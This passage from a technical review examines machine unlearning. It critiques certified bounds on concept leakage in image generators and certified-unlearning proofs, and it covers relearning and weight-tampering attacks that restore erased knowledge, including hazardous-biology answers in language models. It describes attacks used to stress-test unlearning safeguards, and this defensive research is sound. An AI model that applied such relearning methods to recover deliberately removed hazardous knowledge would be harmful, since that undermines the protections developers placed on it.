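The image classifier found violence in only 15.8% of the images. Most of the bound comes from lost embeddings and unreliable classifiers.

The guarantee assumes that the classifiers make errors at the same rate on the moved embeddings and their images as on the labelled examples used to measure e₁ and e₂. This is doubtful for the text classifier unless the labelled examples also lie near its decision boundary, where it is most likely to make errors.

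The guarantee also covers only the 600 starting prompts. Mansi and colleagues generate about 138,000 embeddings and 12,000 images from these prompts, and correctly argue that the random steps are independent even when they start from the same prompt. But taking more steps around the same prompts gives no information about other prompts. If the 600 were a random sample of all prompts about the concept, the same inequality would need an allowance of about 0.07 for the image term alone, instead of 0.015.

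### The four exceptions

Mansi and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on two generators and three categories: artistic styles, harmful content and celebrities. In 32 of the 36 cases, their bound was higher than the success rate of every attack they tried. They conclude that attacks can greatly underestimate the remaining leakage.

The comparison does not establish this, because an upper bound can be high just because it is loose. For celebrities removed from SD-Turbo with the SSD method, the bound was 65.2%, and the best attack succeeded 13.3% of the time. The average leakage could be anywhere from zero to 65.2%.

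In the other four cases, an attack did better than the bound:

| Generator | Unlearning method | Category | Bound | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | MACE | Styles | 42.7% | 50.2% |
| SD-Turbo | MACE | Harmful content | 21.9% | 25.0% |
| SDXL-Turbo | MACE | Harmful content | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| SDXL-Turbo | CoGFD | Styles | 15.1% | 15.3% |

These cases do not contradict the theorem, because the bound and the attack rate are averages over different prompts. But they show that the bound does not limit what an attacker can achieve. Mansi and colleagues suggest that a single direction misses the attackers' prompts, which are mostly strings of word fragments with little meaning. They regard such prompts as unrealistic, but an attacker has no reason to avoid them if they work.

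Xuan and Li's condition covers every allowed input, so a single working prompt is enough for a model to fail it. In each of the 36 cases, at least one attack had a success rate above zero, so the models fail in the other 32 too.

Some of the lowest bounds are also hard to reconcile with the formula. In a separate comparison of classifier designs, the chosen classifiers had error rates of 5.8% and 6.9% on SD-Turbo. These rates and the 0.04 allowance add up to about 0.17, before counting any leaks or lost embeddings. Five of the 18 bounds for SD-Turbo are lower than that, and the lowest is 0.051. Either the classifiers were much more accurate for those concepts, or the reported bounds leave out part of the error.

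The method is at least faster than the two attacks that adapt to the model, taking 25 minutes on one graphics processor compared with their 40 and 114 minutes. A sound version of this bound would be useful to an auditor who wants to know how often ordinary variations of a prompt bring a concept back.

### Damage to related concepts

A model could pass any of these tests by losing its abilities altogether, so a certificate also has to leave the retained outputs intact. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that for some concepts this is impossible. A horse and a donkey produce similar activations, the numbers inside an image generator, so removing one should disturb the other. Their theorem puts a minimum on the disturbance:

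γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

Here ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the model still produces the forgotten concept. The disturbance, γ, is the distance that unlearning moves the activations at one layer, averaged over prompts for all other concepts. To measure the overlap, κ, the researchers enlarge every concept's region of activations by a fixed radius, then calculate the share of the forgotten concept's region that other concepts also occupy. They estimate κ at 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

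The constant L links activations to pictures: if two activations are a distance D apart, the probability of drawing a horse may differ by at most L · D. The argument then has three steps:

1. A prompt that always produced a horse must now do so with probability at most ε, so its activations must move by at least (1 − ε)/L.
2. A share κ of the prompts for other concepts have activations in the overlap, where the same minimum applies.
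3. The average movement over those prompts is therefore at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

With their estimate of L = 0.174 and ε = 0.05, the activations for horse prompts must move by about 5.5, and the average for other concepts by about 4.4.

The assumptions behind this are much stronger than they look. The researchers estimated L by changing the prompt in the original model, but step 1 compares the original model with the unlearned one on the same prompt. If unlearning changes only what happens after the chosen layer, the horse can disappear while the activations at that layer stay the same. Something similar happened in their results with a method called SEOT, which removed the concept from 82.6% of images made with direct prompts. They excluded it from the measurements at one layer because its effect there was too small to detect.

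Step 2 wrongly infers from the 81% of the horse region that overlaps with other concepts that 81% of prompts for other concepts fall in the overlap. The experiments use 64 other concepts, and seven of them are close neighbours of the horse. Even if every prompt for those seven fell in the overlap, the share would be 7/64, or 11%, and the minimum would drop from 4.4 to about 0.6. With thousands of other concepts, the minimum would be close to zero. The proof requires the two proportions to match, which is stated as an extra assumption in an appendix.

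The minimum movement also doesn't necessarily apply in the overlap. A donkey prompt that never produced a horse already satisfies the requirement, so its activations don't have to move. The assumption about L implies that such a prompt is at least 1/0.174, or about 5.7, away from every prompt that always produces a horse, so the two regions can overlap only because the researchers enlarged them.

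The theorem therefore does not prove that robust erasure must damage related concepts. The experiments are better evidence that current methods do. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods for erasing five concepts from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The indirect prompts in the table describe a concept's typical setting, such as a jockey at a racetrack, without naming the concept.

| Method | Concept absent, direct prompts (%) | Concept returns, indirect prompts (%) | Related concepts preserved (%) |
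|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

On average, no method both removed the concept from more than 90% of direct images and preserved more than 80% of related ones. Damage tended to grow with overlap. STEREO preserved 32% of the concepts related to castles, but only 2% of those related to dogs, which had the highest overlap (0.89).

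There were exceptions for individual concepts with little overlap. SEOT removed castles from 98% of images from direct prompts and preserved 98% of related concepts, although castles still appeared in 6.5% of images from indirect prompts. The trend was weaker in five other concepts, where the average preserved share fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as the estimated overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

Wang and colleagues also calculate the value of L that would make the bound exact for STEREO and find nearly the same value for all five original concepts, between 0.0032 and 0.0035. However, they measured the overlap at one layer and the movement at another. Using their overlap estimates for the layer where they measured movement gives values that are no longer close, ranging from 0.0015 for cats to 0.0050 for castles.

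For Xuan and Li's condition, a minimum amount of damage does follow in some cases, from the triangle inequality alone. Suppose a retained photograph, z, is within the budget of a forgotten photograph, x, and the original model's outputs for the two are a distance s apart. The unlearned model's output on z must be more than t from f(x), so

d(f_u(z), f(z)) > t − s.

With t = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the output on the retained photograph has to move by more than 0.4. This holds for every unlearning method, whatever the network's internals. At a budget of 8/255, only near-duplicate photographs are close enough for the conflict to arise. With an unlimited budget, as for generators, the attacker can reach every retained input, so the conflict arises whenever a retained input's original output is within t of a forgotten one.

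## Does certified unlearning establish robust unlearning?

Certified unlearning, or (ε, β)-unlearning, guarantees that unlearning and retraining produce nearly the same probability distribution over models. It does not bound the outputs of a single unlearned model over a ball of inputs, as a network verifier does. It therefore guarantees robustness only to the extent that the retrained models are robust, which is not always the case.

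The earliest proofs rely on the training loss being convex in the weights, not on the attacker's objective being convex in the perturbation.

### One Newton step

The 2020 method of Guo and colleagues applies to linear models such as logistic regression. Write L(w) for the loss on the retain set at weights w, including a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some positive number μ in every direction. If w_ret are the retrained weights, where the gradient of L is zero, then strong convexity gives

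(∇L(w) − ∇L(w_ret)) · (w − w_ret) ≥ μ ‖w − w_ret‖².

The second gradient is zero, and the left side is at most ‖∇L(w)‖ · ‖w − w_ret‖. Dividing by the distance leaves

‖w − w_ret‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / μ.

The gradient is therefore zero only at w_ret, so the retrained optimum is unique. A developer can also use the gradient at the current weights to bound their distance from w_ret without knowing where w_ret is.

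To get close to w_ret, the developer takes one Newton step from the original weights:

w_new = w_old − H⁻¹ ∇L(w_old).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the weights. The step moves the weights to the point where the gradient would be zero if the Hessian were constant. The Hessian usually varies, so some gradient remains. If the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance, the norm of the remaining gradient is at most (M/2) · ‖w_new − w_old‖², by Taylor's theorem.

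Even a tiny distance from the retrained weights can reveal that an example was in the training data, so the last step hides the distance with Gaussian noise. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, take the amount from differential privacy. If Δ is the proved limit on the distance and ε is at most 1, a sufficient standard deviation for each weight is

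σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/β)).

(Guo and colleagues put the noise in the training loss instead, but the later methods add it to the weights.)

Suppose a model has a single weight and its loss on the retain set is L(w) = e^w + w²/2 − w. The gradient is e^w + w − 1, which is zero at w = 0, so the retrained weight is 0. The curvature is e^w + 1, which is always above 1, so μ can be 1. Suppose also that training on all the data gave a weight of 0.2. The gradient there is 0.421 and the curvature is 2.221, so the Newton step subtracts 0.421/2.221, or about 0.190.

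| | Weight | Gradient on the retain set | Proved distance from the retrained weight | Noise for ε = 1, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.2000 | 0.4214 | 0.4214 | 1.59 |
| After the step | 0.0103 | 0.0207 | 0.0207 | 0.078 |

The step reduces the necessary noise by a factor of about 20. The proved distance is still twice the true one, because the curvature near zero is about 2 and the proof uses the minimum curvature, which is 1. In practice, the developer has to set the noise from a bound that holds for every possible forget set, since noise tailored to one deletion could itself reveal something about the deleted data.

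### Damping the Hessian

The loss of a neural network can have many minima, and its curvature can be zero or negative in some directions. There is then no positive μ to divide by, and a Newton step can be enormous or lead towards a maximum. Zhang and colleagues add a constant, λ, to the curvature in every direction:

w_new = w_old − (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(w_old).

They also keep the length of the weight vector at or below a limit, C, throughout training. They assume that the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance and require λ to be larger than the Hessian's norm. If λ_min is the lowest curvature in any direction, they prove that

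‖w_new − w_ret‖ ≤ 2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min).

This bound does not require convexity, but it is very weak. Two weight vectors of length at most C are never more than 2C apart. When λ_min is negative, as it usually is for a network, the fraction (MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min) is greater than 1, so the bound is above 2C. The developer could get a better guarantee by skipping the Newton step and adding noise to the original model.

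For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report that the bound on the distance to the retrained weights fell from 35,078 without damping to 43.8 with λ = 10,000, while the true distance stayed between 26.2 and 26.5. With so much damping the step is almost zero, so the original model must also be roughly 26.2 from the retrained weights. The undamped step ended slightly further away.

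With a bound of 43.8, ε = 1 and β = 0.001, the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 165 on every weight, which would destroy the network's accuracy. Yet test accuracy was 83.04% both before and after unlearning, so the experiment must have used far less noise. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) mentions a fixed noise level of 0.01 as a precedent from this and other papers. At that level, a distance of 43.8 corresponds to an ε of nearly 10 million, which is too large to provide a meaningful guarantee.

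Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they set M and a similar constant by hand, which makes the certified level imprecise. Their unlearned model labelled 87.8% of the forgotten images correctly, close to the original model's 88.0% and well above the retrained model's 82.7%. However, these figures varied by several points between runs.

### Deletions that change the data

Deletion requests often come from one group of users or concern one kind of content. The retain set then has a different mix of examples from the original data, so the retrained weights are further from the original weights and a single Newton step is less accurate. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) shows that one-step methods need excessive noise in such cases.

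They take many short Newton steps instead, each within a trust region, a ball around the current weights in which the quadratic approximation is reliable. If a step lowers the loss by much less than the approximation predicted, the method rejects it and shrinks the ball. After a deliberately biased deletion from CIFAR-10, the one-step method of Zhang and colleagues was 9.28 points less accurate than its retrained baseline, and the trust-region method was 3.15 points less accurate than its own. The trust-region model was 4.49 points more accurate than the one-step model, and the rest of the improvement arises because its baseline was 1.64 points less accurate.

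The proof reintroduces the assumption of strong convexity. Guo and Cao assume that the damped loss has a curvature of at least μ everywhere the search goes, then apply the strong-convexity inequality to the distance between the search's final point and the retrained minimum. Both points must therefore lie in the same strongly convex region, but a network retrained on a different mix of data may end up in another one.

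### Rewinding the training

Mu and Klabjan compare two training runs that start from the same weights, so they don't need a unique minimum. The developer trains for T steps of gradient descent and saves the weights from K steps before the end. When a deletion request arrives, the developer returns to those weights, takes K steps on the retain set alone and adds noise.

The runs differ only because the forget set contributed to the first T − K steps. If every example's gradient has length at most G and changes by at most L per unit of distance, the two runs can separate only so fast. For m deleted examples out of n and a step size η, the noise is

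σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/β)) / (L n ε),

h(K) = [(1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηL)^K.

At K = T, the developer has retrained completely and h is zero. Before that, h can remain very large. With T = 100, ηL = 0.1 and 1% of the data deleted, rewinding half of the training reduces the noise by only 5% compared with no rewinding, and rewinding 90 of the 100 steps reduces it by 43%. Most of the reduction comes as K approaches T, because each remaining step can multiply any earlier difference by up to 1.1.

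The experiments compared methods at a fixed noise level of 0.01. In one task, a network classified photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female. Mu and Klabjan report the area under the curve (AUC), for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC on test images was 0.953 after rewinding 74% of the training, compared with 0.984 after retraining without noise. On hospital records, where the network predicted the length of a patient's stay, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.733 and 0.732 respectively. The theorem covers gradients over the whole data set, but the networks trained on batches of examples, and Mu and Klabjan had to estimate L and G by sampling.

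### Fine-tuning with noise

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, make no assumptions about the loss. They shrink the original weights to a length of at most C₀ and fine-tune on the retain set for T steps. At each step they shorten the gradient to a length of at most C₁ and add fresh noise. Because they enforce these limits, they do not have to estimate any property of the network. With a learning rate of γ, the noise at each step is

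σ = (3/ε) · √(ln(1/β)/T) · (C₀ + C₁γT).

The noise per step can be small if T is large and the learning rate is low, but the total does not shrink. Over T steps, independent noise adds up to a standard deviation of √T · σ, which is at least 3C₀√ln(1/β)/ε. With C₀ = 1, ε = 1 and β = 0.001, this minimum is 7.9 for each weight. Adding all the noise at once to the shrunken original would require a standard deviation of 7.6. Any advantage must therefore come from spreading the noise out, so that training can repair some of the damage between steps.

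Koloskova and colleagues report better performance than existing baselines, using tighter and more complicated noise formulas. A second version of the method also shrinks the weights at every step, which removes the original model's influence exponentially fast. Its theorem requires each step to shrink the weights by more than half, so after ten steps less than 0.1% of the original weights is left and the developer is nearly training from scratch.

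### What the guarantee implies for a recovery attack

If one of these certificates holds with a useful ε, a bound on recovery attacks follows from the post-processing rule. Under this rule, which Hsu and colleagues cite, any calculation on two indistinguishable models gives indistinguishable results.

Consider an attacker who has only the released model, the forgotten photographs and their old labels. Let W be the set of models on which the attack succeeds. The definition of (ε, β)-unlearning applies to every set of models, including this one, so

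Pr[attack succeeds on the unlearned model] ≤ e^ε · Pr[attack succeeds on a retrained model] + β.

If the attack uses random starting points, the inequality holds for each choice of them and therefore also for the average.

W can also be the set of all models in which some perturbation within the budget restores the old label of at least one forgotten photograph, whether or not any attacker finds that perturbation. If recovery means the return of the old label, the inequality then bounds the probability that the unlearned model fails the robust condition. The bound covers the whole forget set at once and requires no search through the unlearned network.

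With ε = 1, the multiplier is about 2.72. If 2% of retrained models fail, at most about 5.4% of unlearned ones do. If 94% of retrained models fail, the upper bound exceeds 100% and is useless. But the definition also applies to the models that resist the attack. Only 6% of retrained models resist it, so at most 16.3% of unlearned models can, and at least 83.7% must fail.

| Attack's success rate on retrained models | Lowest possible rate on unlearned models | Highest possible rate on unlearned models |
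|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.001% |
| 2% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 18% | 82% |
| 94% | 84% | 98% |

*For ε = 1 and β = 0.00001.*

A certificate therefore gives robust unlearning when retrained models are robust, but when retrained models usually fail the robustness criterion, most certified unlearned models fail it too. Xuan and Li's retrained model labelled 94% of individually deleted CIFAR-10 photographs correctly without any attack. If that is the typical rate, a certified unlearned model must label a randomly chosen deleted photograph correctly at least 84% of the time. Tightening ε to 0.1 would raise the minimum to 93%.

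The certificate also allows unlearned models to recognise perturbed copies more often than retrained models do. With ε = 1, they could do so up to about 2.7 times as often on average, so a residual-knowledge ratio above 1 does not contradict the guarantee.

The bound could be valuable for forgetting a whole class, where Xuan and Li's attack recovered nothing from retrained models. But it is hard to show that retrained models rarely fail. If a developer retrains ten models and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, which limits the unlearned model's failure rate only to about 70%. Reducing the 26% to 2% takes 149 retrained models without a failure, and unlearning is meant to avoid retraining altogether. The attack used to test those models could also miss perturbations that work.

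The reference model in the inequality is sometimes a noisy version of the retrained model. Zhang and colleagues add noise to the retrained model, and Koloskova and colleagues put it through the same noisy fine-tuning as the unlearned model. The noise is necessary because if retraining always gave exactly the same weights, an unlearned model with random noise would almost never match them. To use the bound, a developer must therefore measure the attack's success on the noisy reference model.

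The definition of certified unlearning does not require the model to perform well on the retain set. Mu and Klabjan point out that a developer could satisfy it by having both procedures ignore the data and output random weights. The retain condition of robust unlearning therefore needs a separate check.

### Attackers who have the original model

The bound may fail if the attacker also has the original model, because the definition concerns only the distribution of the unlearned model, not the joint distribution of the original and unlearned models. Xuan and Li's attack takes its target from the original model, so the bound may not cover it. The bound does cover a version of the attack that uses only the old label.

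An artificial example shows how much someone can learn by comparing the original model with the unlearned one. Suppose training stores a random whole number from 0 to 255 in a weight that has no effect on the output. To unlearn a photograph, the developer retrains on the retain set, adds one of the photograph's colour values to the original model's random number, subtracts 256 if the sum exceeds 255, and stores the result in the same weight. The stored number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 255, as in a retrained model, so this is exact unlearning with ε and β both zero. But if the original model contains 137 and the unlearned one contains 81, anyone who has both can work out that the colour value was 200.

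Adding fresh noise to the weights avoids this problem if the proven bound on their distance from the retrained weights holds for every original model. An attacker who has the original and unlearned models then succeeds with probability at most e^ε times that of an attacker who has the original and a newly retrained model, plus β.

However, that second attacker may already do well. In the celebrity experiment, Mu and Klabjan tried to distinguish photographs of deleted people from photographs of people who were never in the data. When the attack used only the outputs of the model retrained without noise, it scored 0.50, no better than guessing. When it could also compare them with the original model's outputs, it scored 0.81. Rewinding with noise reduced this to between 0.68 and 0.77. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same kind of leak with exact unlearning. Closeness to a retrained model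 cannot prevent this leak, because much of the information comes from the original model, which was trained on the deleted data.

### Adversarial examples for a particular model

Hsu and colleagues' Proposition 1 seems to contradict the post-processing rule. Adversarial examples are computed from a model, so the rule limits how much the probabilities of finding them can differ between unlearned and retrained models to a factor of e^ε, with an allowance of β. According to the proposition, the probabilities of finding particular examples differ by a factor of at least e^(2ε) with probability 2β/(1 − e^−ε). Hsu and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples can be easier to tell apart than the models themselves.

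The apparent conflict comes from mixing two kinds of probability. The post-processing rule averages over all the models a procedure might produce, while the proof of the proposition starts from one particular model and compares how often the two procedures produce it. Suppose unlearning produces one model once in 2,000 runs and otherwise draws from the same distribution as retraining, which never produces that model. The ratio of the two probabilities is infinite for this model, so anyone who receives it can be sure it came from unlearning. But over all runs, no attack's success rate can differ between the procedures by more than 0.0005, which a β of 0.0005 allows.

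An attack on a given model also finds the same examples, with the same probabilities, whichever procedure produced the model. The proof multiplies the probability of finding an example on that model by the probability of producing the model, then treats the product as the probability of finding the example. The proposition cannot be right as stated, because it is supposed to hold for every set of inputs, including the set of all inputs. An adversarial example is certain to be in that set for both models, so the proposition would require either 1 ≤ e^(−2ε) or e^(2ε) ≤ 1, and both are false for every positive ε.

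As in the disagreement theorem, the stated probability is only an upper limit, so it is compatible with the post-processing rule, which still limits the attack's average success.

Robust unlearning is a condition on the one model that a developer releases. A certificate might guarantee that at most 5.4% of unlearned models fail this condition, but the developer cannot tell from it which ones fail. To find out whether the released model is among them, the developer still has to attack that model or prove a bound on its outputs.

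## Does the criterion extend to changes in the weights?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so a model that doesn't produce the forgotten output for any altered image may still produce it after a little more training. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), further training brought a language model's score on the forgotten material back to 78.2, close to the original 78.9, after several other recovery methods had failed.

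The criterion needs only a small change to cover this. Write f_u(x; w) for the unlearned model's output on x when its weights are w. The first condition becomes

d(f_u(x; w + δ), f(x)) > t for every x in the forget set and every δ of size at most r,

where δ now changes the weights and the image stays unaltered.

For simple models, convexity in the weights is now the relevant kind, because the perturbation applies to the weights. In the earlier two-pixel example, the cat photograph had a score of −1. A change of Euclidean size r to the two weights and the constant can raise that score by at most 1.22r, so the label "cat" cannot return at any budget below about 0.82.

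A weight change affects every input, so an attacker could raise the bias term for "aeroplane" until the model gave that answer for every image. The same change would work on a model that had never seen an aeroplane, so a tester also has to check that the attacked model still works on other images.

### A budget on distance

In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues searched for such changes in small CIFAR-10 classifiers that had unlearned a class. They used projected gradient descent on the weights, with Euclidean budgets of up to 0.8. After gradient ascent or influence unlearning, the attack restored accuracy on the class almost to its original level. A model fine-tuned on the retain set stayed close to the retrained model at a budget of 0.4 and was below it at 0.8.

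Fine-tuning did much worse against altered images, which Xuan and Li's attack used to recover nearly every label. The two groups used different networks, but the contrast suggests that a method's resistance to one kind of perturbation is little evidence that it resists the other.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound for changed weights. It works like randomised smoothing, with the noise on the weights instead of the image. The tester makes many noisy copies of the unlearned model and finds an accuracy on the forgotten data that nearly all of them stay at or below. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. After any shift of size at most r, a noisy copy of the shifted model stays at or below that accuracy with probability at least q, provided that the share of the tester's copies that do so is at least

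Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ).

With q = 0.9 and r = σ, the share has to be 98.9%.

This guarantee is much weaker than it looks, because it covers a noisy copy of the attacked model, and an attacker would not add the noise. The noise also has to be thousands of times larger than the shift it guards against. A network of the kind attacked has about 11 million weights, so noise of σ on each has a total length of about 3,300σ. To cover a budget of 0.4 with noise of 0.1 per weight, which would probably ruin the network anyway, the share would have to exceed 99.99999%. Checking that would require tens of millions of noisy copies.

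A second theorem extends the bound to certified unlearning. The probability in this theorem depends on how often a retrained model is within distance r of the model the tester checked. In the certified-unlearning experiments described earlier, one CIFAR-10 network was at a distance of about 26 from its retrained counterpart, so at a budget of 0.4 the probability may be practically zero. The proof also uses the whole budget for the distance between the two models, leaving none for the attacker.

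### A budget on training

Counting training steps describes the attacker more directly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define recovery time as the number of steps until the expected loss on the attacker's data falls to a threshold, L₀:

T = min{k : E[L(w_k)] ≤ L₀},

where w_k are the weights after k steps. The number means something only for a stated attack, including which weights it trains, the optimiser and the step size. One can also count the examples or tokens that the attacker has to supply, which matters most when the forgotten material is hard to obtain.

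With a distance budget of r, the criterion requires that no model within distance r of the unlearned weights produces the old output, including models that no training run would reach. Recovery time measures how long a particular kind of training takes to restore that output. If the criterion holds and each training step moves the weights by at most s, recovery takes at least r/s steps. Slow recovery does not prove that the criterion holds, because a model with the old output may be nearby even if training takes a long time to reach it.

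Every model fails against an attacker with unlimited steps and data, who can teach it the material. A retrained model is therefore the natural comparison here too. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes such a definition, in which an unlearned model is tamper-resistant if, after the same fine-tuning, it does no better on the forgotten data than a retrained model. Earlier work on images found that retrained models stayed robust when the fine-tuning used only retained data. But in the 2026 paper's experiments, on networks that store facts as links between entities, the retrained model recovered forgotten facts too.

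An unlearned model can also relearn more slowly than a retrained one. *UNO* (2025) gave image generators 50 updates on 20 forgotten examples. On handwritten digits, every unlearned generator then produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained one did. Results on other data sets differed sharply, and each came from a single run.

The attacker may not even need the forgotten material. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines a small network in which fine-tuning on unrelated data could bring back an erased concept. The weights moved almost entirely back along the direction in which the erasure had pushed them.

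### A recovery time in closed form

Rosati and colleagues work out one convex case exactly. The model is a single weight, w, which is also its output, and the loss on an example with label y is ½(w − y)². One example is labeled 1 or −1, and all the others are labeled 0. Training starts at w = 0 and uses each example once.

With a training step of 0.5, each example moves w halfway to its label. If the example with the unusual label, say 1, comes last, w ends at 0.5. If four others follow it, each halves w, which ends at about 0.031.

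The attacker then trains on the unusual example alone with a step of 0.1. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining error and so multiplies the loss by 0.81. If the loss starts at L and the threshold is 0.01, the recovery time is

T = ln(L/0.01) / (−2 ln 0.9), rounded up.

| | Example came last | Four others followed | Never trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weight | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Loss on the example | 0.125 | 0.469 | 0.5 |
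| Smallest weight change that recovers it | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Recovery time | 12 steps | 19 steps | 19 steps |

Recovery time does not distinguish the model in the middle column from one that never saw the example. But the middle model's weight has the same sign as the example's label, so anyone who reads the weight can tell whether the label was 1 or −1. Slow recovery is therefore not evidence that the data's influence is gone.

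The figure of 19 steps also depends on the attacker's step size. On the same model, the attack takes 3 steps with a step size of 0.5 and one step with a step size of 1. Convexity makes it possible to calculate exactly how many steps each attack takes, but the attacker can still choose a faster attack.

### Same outputs, different weights

Another weakness of both budgets is that they depend on how the developer parameterizes the model. For example, if a model outputs a·b·x and unlearning has set a to 0, the output is 0 whatever the values of b and x. The attacker wants a·b = 1 and trains only a, on the input x = 1, with a step size of 0.01 and a loss threshold of 0.01. Exact recovery requires changing a by 1/b, and each training step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.01b².

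| b | Output before the attack | Weight change for exact recovery | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 19,560 steps |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 195 steps |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 step |

No test of the outputs could distinguish these three models, but their distances differ by a factor of 100 and their recovery times by far more. The first model is not really safer, because an attacker who raised the step size from 0.01 to 1 would need 195 steps for it, the same as for the second.

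Networks with many layers have the same freedom, because one layer can scale down what another scales up. Rosati and colleagues tested the effect with a small classifier on top of a frozen language model. They set the classifier's trainable weights to zero before the attack, so its initial outputs were the same at every scale of the frozen weights. At full scale, the attack reached 70% accuracy in a median of one step. At a fiftieth of that scale it took 306 steps, and at still smaller scales it did not reach 70% within 500. A suitable learning rate would restore the original speed exactly at every scale above zero.

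### Why removing information does not guarantee slow recovery

Rosati and colleagues define a certificate of resistance as a lower bound on recovery time, calculated from a quantity measured on the released model. The bound must hold for every model and every attack data set in a stated class, and for the fastest attack in a stated family. It is useful only if it exceeds one step.

Mutual information looks promising. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. If the model's internal representation has zero mutual information with the forgotten labels, no probe, linear or not, can predict the labels from it better than by guessing. This guarantee is much stronger than that of LEACE, which covers only linear probes.

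Zero mutual information between a model's output and the label does not guarantee slow recovery. Suppose the input X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the label is X, and the model outputs aX. When a = 0, the output is always 0, so it contains no information about the label. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², whose gradient at a = 0 is −1, so a single gradient step of size 1 gives a = 1 and a perfect model. A certificate based only on mutual information must give the same lower bound on recovery steps to every model where mutual information is zero, so that bound cannot exceed one step.

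The opposite extreme is also possible. If the output is abX and both weights are zero, mutual information is again zero, but so are both gradients, and plain gradient descent never moves. (A small random nudge would free it.)

The model with a = 0 may never have seen the labels, and the attacker's own data supplied them. The example therefore shows only that a model may relearn information very quickly after all of it has been deleted, which is no objection to treating unlearning as deletion. Rosati and colleagues likewise present the result as a limit on certificates, and accept that unlearning and data filtering can still slow an attack.

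### The Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues then applied the argument to two published language models with 6.9 billion parameters, from a project called Deep Ignorance. The project's developers had trained one on unfiltered text and the other on text without hazardous biology, and reported that filtering made the second more resistant to tampering. Rosati and colleagues rescaled some weights in each model without changing its outputs, and fine-tuned the original and rescaled versions of both models on WMDP-Bio's multiple-choice questions for 293 steps.

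| Model | Median steps to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions (%) | Final accuracy, new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9 ± 1.8 | 60.0 ± 2.2 |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5 ± 5.0 | 45.3 ± 4.1 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 125 | 69.3 ± 4.4 | 54.0 ± 5.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 225 | 61.5 ± 7.6 | 42.7 ± 5.4 |

Rescaling made the filtered model learn its training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model, which had been trained on all the hazardous text, learn more slowly than the filtered one. A difference in recovery time between two models may therefore be unrelated to the knowledge they contain.

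Rosati and colleagues restrict this conclusion to "these runs and budget". They used three random seeds, which changed only the order of the questions, and one optimiser (plain SGD) at one learning rate. They recorded accuracy every 25 steps, so results of 125 and 150 steps are only one measurement apart. In their introduction, they go further and suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance after accounting for the choice of scale.

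The table doesn't establish that. By their own reasoning, a fair comparison uses the fastest version of each model, but they sped up only the filtered one. Even then, it remained 6 points behind the unfiltered model on new questions, which test knowledge better than questions the attack trained on. There were only 100 new questions, so the 6-point gap could be chance or a real benefit of filtering.

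The effect can be large in an unlearned model too. Rosati and colleagues unlearned two news topics from a small BERT model. In a test with one seed, rescaling cut the model's recovery time from 280 steps to 25.

### Training against nearby weights

Without convexity, nobody has a formula for the recovery time of a real network, so researchers attack a defended model and measure how much of the unlearned knowledge returns. The defences below have no proved lower bound on recovery time, and weak attack settings can make any of them look more robust than it is.

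Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, build the distance budget into unlearning itself. Their method minimises

max over δ of size at most r of L_forget(w + δ) + λ · L_retain(w),

where L_forget is low when the model has forgotten. This is adversarial unlearning with the perturbation moved from the pixels to the weights. They solve the inner problem approximately, by treating the loss as a straight slope and taking one step of length r up it. The result is close to adding a penalty of r times the length of the gradient, which favours flat regions where small changes matter little. The technique is called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

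In their motivating attack, one pass over 20, 40 or 60 forgotten examples was enough to restore hazardous answers in a 7-billion-parameter model unlearned with NPO. They report that SAM consistently improved resistance on two benchmarks. But SAM tests only one point in the ball at each training step, so resistance at the other points is unproven. An attacker can also leave the ball by training for longer. SAM did less well in later tests. Its protection deteriorated markedly under longer attacks in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), and its benefit was inconsistent in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

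### Starting again from damaged weights

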